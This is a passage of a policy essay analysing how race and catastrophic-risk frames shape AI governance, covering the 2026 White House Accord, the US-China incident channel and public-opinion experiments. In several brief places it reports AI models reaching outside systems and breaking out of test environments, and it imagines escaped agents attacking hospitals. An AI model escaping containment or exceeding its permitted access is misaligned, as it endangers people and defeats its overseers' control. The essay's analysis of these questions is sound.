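Between the UN speech and the order, Xi Jinping made a three-day state visit to Washington. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for reporting incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's new term.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some commentators compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that neither side has explained what kind of incident would justify using it. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and began attacking American hospitals, a call from Beijing could stop American officials from treating the attack as an act of war. But the company might not know for days that the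 agents were its own, and Chinese officials might hesitate to admit it to a rival.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Still, an agreement to tell each other about accidents makes sense only if accidents could hurt both countries, which is the premise of the catastrophic-risk frame's case for cooperation. Trump had called such fears a hoax two weeks earlier.

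American officials soon stressed that they had conceded little. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Within days of the summit, Trump himself rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On AI, the two governments therefore agreed to little more than regular talks and an incident channel. These measures are roughly what enemies need to avoid a war neither wants, and they don't commit either government to making AI safer.

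### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the one-page text. The accord commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to four layers of control.

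1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
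4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the sentence about hacking to that summer's incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models being tested had reached outside systems. Mascellino also notes that the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements.

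Three years earlier, in July 2023, Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to a White House fact sheet. Comparing the two lists shows which parts of the safety agenda survived the change of president.

| | Biden's commitments (2023) | Trump's Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety checks** | Tests before release, partly by independent experts | Monitoring during training and use, with an internal and an external check |
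| **Dangers named** | Biology, cyberattacks, self-copying models, effects on society | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, models that hack |
| **Role of the board** | None | An independent committee oversees the checks |
| **Bias and privacy** | Companies promise research on both | Not among the four layers |
| **Reports to the public** | Companies publish their models' abilities and limits | Not among the four layers |
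| **Labels on AI-made content** | Companies promise to develop them | Not among the four layers |
| **Legal force** | None | None |

The Accord is in some ways the stronger text on control of the models. It covers training as well as release, and gives directors a duty that would be awkward to deny in court after an accident. But it drops nearly everything that concerned people outside the company, including rejected job applicants and readers who cannot tell a fake photograph from a real one. The renaming of the two institutes in 2025 had followed the same pattern.

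The Accord also has obvious gaps. Each company picks its own auditor, and the four layers include no deadline, penalty or duty to publish the auditor's findings. They also don't address the pace of development, which was the point of Amodei's essay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

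In one sentence, the signers accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If any of the six companies opposed such a law, a future Congress could quote that sentence against them.

### Guardrails, but not robust regulation

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The choice of Clayton matters more than the name because an intelligence director is likely to ask what foreign governments could do with AI, or what a model could do to a power grid. A labour or consumer-protection official would have asked about other things and held more of the discussion in public.

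Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

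These two remarks describe the administration's position better than the word "hoax" did. Trump now accepts that AI can be dangerous, and he will accept safeguards as long as they barely reduce the American lead. A supporter of the catastrophic-risk frame would put safety first, and accept a lead only if it barely reduced safety. The two would agree about an outside auditor who takes a week, but disagree about one who needs a year or who concludes that a company should not release its model at all.

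### Displaced, absorbed or renamed?

The catastrophic-risk frame does not appear to have displaced the race frame in Washington. The best evidence that the government would accept slower American development for fear of what AI might do is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. Officials kept a leading American company from offering its best products for nearly three weeks, which is hard to explain if only speed mattered to them. But they used export controls, the usual tool of the race frame, and lifted the restriction in less time than many safety studies take. In September, Trump refused a slowdown that three of the competing AI companies had requested.

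The change went beyond vocabulary. Calling AI "super intelligence" does not change how anyone builds it, but the incident channel and the outside auditors would be real changes if governments and companies follow through. It is uncertain whether they will, because the Accord is barely two months old and nobody outside the companies can yet check much.

The evidence best fits absorption. In Entman's terms, the administration adopted part of the problem identified by the catastrophic-risk frame, models that hack or help to make weapons, but kept the race frame's moral judgement and remedy. Huang expressed the combined view at the signing when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." In this view, safety is a feature of a product that has to win customers. That can justify a good deal of testing, because buyers do not want a model that attacks their suppliers, but it cannot easily justify refusing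 to build something that would sell.

The absorption may not last. Trump had an obvious reason to look responsible five weeks before a congressional election, with AI increasingly unpopular, and that reason has now passed. But a worse incident than those of the summer could suddenly make the voluntary system look inadequate. Congress could also still pass the FRONTIER Act, which would legally require outside audits like those in the Accord.

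### Brussels and Beijing

The shift was slower and less complete in the EU. Ursula von der Leyen had repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023. In February 2025, she told the Paris summit that "the AI race is far from being over" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion in investment. The same week, the Commission dropped a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI. In April, it published a plan to make Europe the "AI continent".

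Yet the AI Act remained in force. While Trump was repealing Biden's order, European officials were writing a code of practice for the most capable models that covers loss of control. In July 2026 lawmakers delayed the duties for hiring programs but left the rules behind the code unchanged, and in August officials gained the power to enforce those rules. In Brussels, too, protection against catastrophe has lately fared better than that against discrimination, although both remain law.

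| | Washington | Brussels | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Rights, with a warning of extinction | Equal rights to develop AI, under human control |
| **2024** | Leadership in safe AI | The AI Act becomes law | Help for poorer countries; oversight of AI safety |
| **2025** | Dominance | The race is not over; the "AI continent" | Self-reliance; AI throughout the economy; global cooperation |
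| **2026** | Dominance with security; "super intelligence" | Simpler rules, later deadlines, new powers over large models | Development first, with sharper warnings about control |

Chinese official language changed least. In October 2023 Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries would have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and developers would be asked to keep it under human control. Both ideas recur in later texts. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for self-reliance in chips and software. That September, Chinese regulators backed a safety framework that included loss of control among the dangers. Chinese diplomats talk mainly about development abroad, while officials at home talk about industry, security and order. They have seldom had to choose publicly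 between racing and safety, because they describe the state as directing both.

Outside the three capitals, the development-and-equity frame has done best wherever every country has a vote. American preferences still influence some results. MeriTalk points out that the New Delhi declaration's emphasis on security and voluntary industry measures fits the Trump administration's positions, even though India organised the summit around sharing AI's benefits. Trump's vocabulary has spread less. Beijing Review still used "AI" in its headline after the summit at which Xi had supposedly agreed to say "super intelligence".

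## Does framing change minds, and does one frame crowd out another?

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, it kept the work on weapons and dropped the work on bias. Two years earlier, many AI ethics researchers had warned that talk of extinction would draw attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people AI was already harming. AI safety researchers mostly replied that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about present harms.

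Both sides were predicting how people respond to a frame, and researchers can test those predictions. The experiments so far suggest that a single message usually changes opinions only a little, and that warnings of extinction do not make the public care less about present harm. They provide much less evidence about how editors, foundations and governments divide their limited space and money.

### The distraction dispute

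In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs extreme risks, quotes it as typical of critics who want to put the subject aside. Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* study, said that October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money and legislative attention. A month later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. That argument suited Meta's interests, as the company would soon oppose California's bill on frontier models.

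*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated. The Lords wanted policymakers to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though they did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also reports a complaint from the Global South that rich countries' fear of extinction attracts investment to the digital economy while poorer countries bear the costs.

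The charge that extinction warnings distract from problems such as bias is most plausible if the total attention paid to AI is fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories a month about AI, 5 of them about bias, and after the warnings it runs 40, 8 of them about bias. Bias has fallen from half the coverage to a fifth, but the number of stories about it has risen. A critic could correctly cite the share, and a safety researcher could correctly cite the number. The number probably matters more for whether the public has heard of a problem, while the share probably matters more for which problem a minister thinks AI policy is about.

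### Three experiments on extinction headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some saw no headlines. The others read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, AI's immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

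Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Changes in bold stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
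|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, about immediate harm too. Only the −0.42 estimate supports the claim of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), so it deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. But in the third study, which was larger, participants rated every statement instead of one per category, and the result was a slight increase. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

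Whatever they had read, respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Taken literally, these ratings mean the end of humanity would have about the same impact as misinformation, so some respondents may have been rating how seriously they took each scenario rather than its impact.

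Participants in the experiments read only five headlines, so the results cannot show what happens to people who read about extinction every week for three years, or to people who stop reading about bias because newspapers have stopped covering it. The rating scales also didn't make participants choose between risks. Someone could rate bias and extinction 9 out of 10 each, but an editor has limited space on the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. It still could if someone funded work on one by cutting funding for the other.

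### Attention and money outside the experiments

Google searches for AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, but they might have risen anyway because ChatGPT had recently increased public interest in AI. In a statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and AI ethics, slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and little change in most other topics. The analyst who built the model works in AI governance, closer to the safety camp, and considers these results weak evidence.

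Funding did not disappear either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. But Ford is devoted to social justice, so it was among the funders least likely to change their budgets because of talk about extinction.

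The charge looks stronger when applied to governments. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international forums were already handling present harms. That was reasonable for one summit, but it helped to give the new institutes the job of preventing catastrophe. The later American retreat from work on bias probably had more to do with President Trump's hostility to diversity programmes than with fear of extinction.

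More recently, warnings about rogue AI in the summer of 2026 did not noticeably reduce everyday worries about the technology, though many other things happened in those months. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Over the next six months, models broke out of test environments and three heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53 percent.

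### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested framing on politicians, whose attention matters more to campaigners than that of survey respondents. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, an invitation to an online seminar on AI policy. They randomly sent each office one of six messages. The message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background about the think tank, and it framed AI in terms of either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

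*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* found that, compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it. The ethical and economic frames did equally well in both parties.

These are relative increases, so if 3 offices in 100 had responded to the background message, about 4 in 100 would have responded to a story. Clicking a link commits a legislator to nothing, and an assistant may have done it. Still, the result matters because it comes from real offices that did not know they were in an experiment. It is also evidence against the idea that politicians find ethics dull, which was one possible reason Schiff detected no public influence on Congress's tweets about it.

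No email mentioned extinction, and the study took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond. People may be more receptive to a frame before they have chosen a side, so the same emails could do worse today.

### Jobs, children and the end of the world

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This format forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

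Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These are plausible guesses that the test did not examine.

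The test shows only how the six messages compare, so the one that came last could still be effective. No one actually signed a petition, either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the winning theme, may therefore produce less action than its score implies. The ranking also had exceptions, such as among people aged 18 to 24, who placed existential risk fourth rather than last.

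Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and advocacy groups and believe the risk of extinction is real. They recommend talking about jobs and children because this could create public demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their strategy would draw attention to present harms, whereas the distraction charge is that safety advocates take attention away from them.

The tone of a message matters as well as its topic. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about extinction raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. A hopeful message raised support for regulation in general more, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work. However, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that describing AI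 as good for the environment lowered support for regulating it and raised support for subsidies.

The clearest sign of one frame crowding out another is a case in which existential fears receded, although the usual charge is that such fears displace other concerns. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people campaigning against biased AI on how to talk about it. In focus groups, some participants had said that AI might one day take over. Hearing that AI is a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness apparently reassured them. Their existential fears moved into the background, and they talked more about what people could control.

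The FrameWorks Institute considers this progress, because it regards the fear of an AI takeover as a misconception. A safety researcher would object that a pattern-finding program without awareness could still break into a power grid. The definition also has a drawback for rights campaigners, because on its own it did not convince people that AI can be biased, and it might even make AI seem more objective.

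### Does talk of China lower support for rules?

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often say it would help China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report, describes an experiment that comes fairly close to testing whether this argument persuades people. All participants first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others also read one of three short articles, in which a senior security official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed for AI to serve all of humanity.

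Participants then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only one of the six possible effects (three articles on two questions) was clear, which was that Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The official's appeal changed little, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way. Hawking's very similar warning also had no clear effect, which makes the result for Musk less convincing.

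This experiment compared arguments about a race that all participants were told to assume, and it included no questions about regulation. Nobody seems to have run the more obvious test of describing the same AI safety law to two random groups, mentioning China to only one, and comparing their support.

Polls give a rough idea of what such a test might find. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling group, asked people whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, then asked again after they had considered China becoming the world leader. The share saying yes rose 14 points, to 33 percent. The poll had no control group, and people who hear a question again right after a warning may guess what the pollster is looking for. Similarly, Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53 percent did if other nations developed them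 first.

Most voters still choose caution when a poll asks them to choose between it and staying ahead in the AI race. In December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

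This does not mean that Americans reject the race frame. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND infers that the public wants winning the race to be a top national priority, but its question mentioned no trade-offs. Most Americans seem to want both U.S. leadership in AI and rules for it. Talk of China probably sways a minority, though that minority could still decide a close vote in Congress.

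### A choice experiment in seven countries

In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for AI rules. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let the researchers measure how much each one affected people's choices.

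People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 percent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This preference for safety was about four times as large as the preferences for government control and for international rules. It was similar for proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war.

The countries differed more on who should make the rules. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between companies and government. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans were divided. The preference for safety was weakest in India and China, and in China it could have arisen by chance (p = 0.072).

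Respondents gave up nothing by choosing the safer proposals, and safety is an attractive word. Those who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them preferred safety more strongly, whereas left–right ideology made no difference. If the sense of danger causes this preference, a frame that makes AI look more dangerous could also change which policies people want. But people who worry about AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that safety preferences were weaker among well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, a group that includes many of the people who write AI rules.

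### The polls of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Labow (2026) reports these figures in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

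The same poll contains some of the best evidence that one worry about AI doesn't crowd out another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many considered it important to protect workers. If 80 percent chose each, at least 60 percent chose both. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

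In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Much of this concern may be fear of what other people will do with AI, which would make it weaker evidence that the catastrophic-risk frame has succeeded. When asked which danger worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The wording of the question also matters. When YouGov asked about the chance that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 41 percent were concerned, while more than 80 percent were concerned about its effects on misinformation and on privacy.

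Fear of extinction has also begun to divide Americans politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Clearer Thinking found in October 2025 that conservatives worried slightly less than others about inequality and discrimination from AI. Fear of extinction has therefore grown most among the people who worry more about bias, the opposite of what one would expect if one fear displaced the other.

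There is less disagreement about policy. The Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

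These majorities are large, but the people in them may not see AI as a priority. In the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed in 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A senator risks little by voting against an AI law that 86 percent of voters support if hardly any of them choose a candidate based on that issue.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

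In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people who worry about AI's present harms cooperate with those who worry about its long-term dangers. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it. Two judges can agree to free a prisoner, for example, one because of the prisoner's rights and the other because the police made a mistake. Similarly, a rights campaigner and a safety researcher could both support outside audits of AI companies without settling which harm matters most.

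Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips and more say for citizens over data centres. A campaigner can therefore argue for a kill switch without predicting catastrophe. Warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals as a reason to fear catastrophe, but not to conservatives. That may be partly because 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, as the Quinnipiac poll found.

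Agreements of this kind work best when the text is short, or when the measure serves both purposes with little extra burden. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which made a single demand. A duty to report serious incidents serves both purposes because the same form can be used to report a wrongful arrest or a model escaping its developer's control.

They tend to fail when somebody has to fill in the details. Suppose a regulator has 100 days to audit a new model, but checking it for bias would take 60 days and checking whether it could help make a biological weapon would take 80. Everyone who campaigned for audits now has to say which harm is more urgent, the question they had agreed to leave open. California's SB 1047 ran into a similar problem once its sponsor had to say which models it covered.

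The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also tries to join the reasons for addressing present harms and for preventing existential catastrophe. She argues that disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and cyberattacks could weaken societies for years until an ordinary crisis brought them down, so an existential catastrophe need not come from one overwhelming AI. If she is right, work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. But her argument would not satisfy a researcher who expects a sudden loss of control, because a society with honest news and fair hiring programs could still lose control of a superintelligence.

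The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues has a related weakness. Parents angry about chatbots may get a law that keeps children off them, which would benefit the children. But the law would do nothing about a model that can break into other companies' computers, and the politicians who passed it could reasonably say they had dealt with AI.

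## Do frames drive policy, or do interests and events?

Researchers can test whether a headline about extinction changes what people think, but they cannot randomly assign frames to governments. To explain why a prime minister set up a safety institute, or why an official forced a model off the market, they have to work backwards from a few decisions, each with several possible causes.

Constructivists think that people first accept a definition of the problem, which then shapes what governments and companies believe their interests are. Realists and others who start from interests think that the powerful already know what they want and pick the frame that helps them get it. A third explanation is that shocks, such as a new model or a serious hack, change both what people say and what they do. If a government that has long encouraged AI exports suddenly bans foreign sales of a model, the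 three explanations predict different things about the ban.

| | Accepted frame | Power and money | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the ban** | Officials had come to think of such models as weapons | A ministry or company that stood to gain had pressed for it | A model had done something alarming |
| **In similar countries** | Those that share the frame act alike, even if their interests differ | Those that share the interests act alike, whatever they say | Those that saw the same shock act at about the same time |
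| **The ban ends when** | People see the models differently | It costs its supporters too much | The danger passes or proves small |
| **Evidence against** | The language appeared only after the decision | The people who decided paid a real price and gained nothing | The ban was ready before the shock |

Each of these tests can mislead. A politician who has already decided on a ban will usually talk about the danger first, so a frame can precede a policy without causing it. Countries that differ in their framing also differ in many other ways, and they copy one another. Policies that contradict the prevailing frame, which seem to be the best evidence, are hard to identify because most frames are loose enough for a determined analyst to make almost any policy fit.

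The explanations can also be combined. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, accepts that policymakers construct the line between vital national interests and routine business, but adds that material conditions make some constructions easier to sustain than others. Chatham House (2026) advises governments to prepare the framing of an AI crisis in advance, which would be pointless if events alone determined how people understood them. It concludes from case studies of past crises that framing matters, along with who has legitimate authority, whether institutions for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align.

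### Britain in 2023

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that a frame changed how the UK approached governing AI. She uses a branch of policy analysis that treats ideas, and not only interests, as causes of what governments do. In her account, after companies released ChatGPT and similar models to the public, talk of "existential threats" created a sense of crisis and framed AI as a threat to humanity's public interest, and British policymakers responded by changing their approach. She suggests that the power to set policymakers' agendas in this way is becoming a distinct kind of power.

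Cheung describes the influence of a fear she does not share. In a 2024 essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, she called the threats "purported" and warned that a vague appeal to the public interest can legitimise what particular people want to do with a technology.

The order of events gives her argument some support. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British policy back to the 2010s. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence, and in July 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones. In April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on large models, largely to make Britain competitive in building and using them. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the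 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement, quoted by Dazed, listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Ministers therefore announced the money before Downing Street publicly spoke of existential threats, but the taskforce's main purpose changed afterwards.

A competing explanation for the summit is that Britain wanted a diplomatic role. The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit* reported the "cynical view" that Sunak wanted some global significance after Brexit. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) was more sympathetic, suggesting that Britain would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. The Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that Britain host a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019.

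The ambition was at least five years old, so it cannot by itself explain why the summit took place in 2023. The existential-threat frame wasn't new either. Stephen Hawking had warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and in 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether it would bring "pink-eyed terminators". Ritchie and colleagues note that Johnson's speech did not immediately lead to policy. ChatGPT was new, and it made both the ambition and the fear seem urgent.

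The frame seems to have influenced the summit's subject. The Lords had wanted a meeting on the ethical use of AI, but the Bletchley summit focused on catastrophic risks. A wish for prestige would explain hosting either meeting but not the change of subject, unless Sunak's advisers judged that safety would attract more important guests.

The event-driven explanation looks incomplete when governments are compared. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* examines three early international responses to generative AI: a G7 process, OECD reports and the British summit. The EU continued with its AI Act and added rules for general-purpose models. The same shock therefore led to a summit in Britain and a statute in the EU. Frames may not explain that difference, because the Commission had proposed its law in 2021 and British ministers had already promised light-touch regulation.

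Someone who explains policy by interests would also expect Britain's refusal to limit developers, because setting up an institute and hosting a summit bring prestige and require very little of the companies.

That explanation also fits what happened after Labour won the election of July 2024. AEI's *The UK’s AI Policy Pivot* (2024) noted a turn towards adopting AI at home. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat, but he presented it to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution, according to the New Statesman (2026). In 2025 Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and renamed its institute. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees this as alignment with the new American priorities, and notes that the institute's public material replaced "societal impacts" with "societal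 resilience". Rachovitsa overstates the change in saying that the institute now covers only security, since it still studies loss of control. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear", and nobody had shown that the models had become safer.

A constructivist could reply that Labour had different ideas, above all about growth. In Britain, officials' language and the taskforce's purpose changed within months of ChatGPT's release, and the frame seems to have influenced which dangers they studied. This evidence cannot show whether Sunak would have held a summit without that frame. The cabinet papers that might settle the question will normally stay closed until the 2040s.

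### Washington in June 2026

The Trump administration's actions appear to directly contradict its words. It spoke of winning a race, then kept some of the best American models from most of their users. The dates below come mainly from Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

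| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **April** | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities |
| **Late May** | The White House abruptly postpones an order on early government access to such models |
| **2 June** | Trump signs a nearly identical order |
| **12 June** | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreigner may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both for everybody |
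| **26 June** | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5; OpenAI, at the government's request, limits GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| **30 June** | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| **8 July** | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

According to the White House, the order's voluntary 30-day access covers models with advanced "cyber capabilities" and comes before they are released even to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

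Events explain why Trump issued the executive order, but bargaining better explains its terms. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the order by pointing to models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human help. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 a week or so later, and the danger from the models had not changed enough in that time to explain the reduction.

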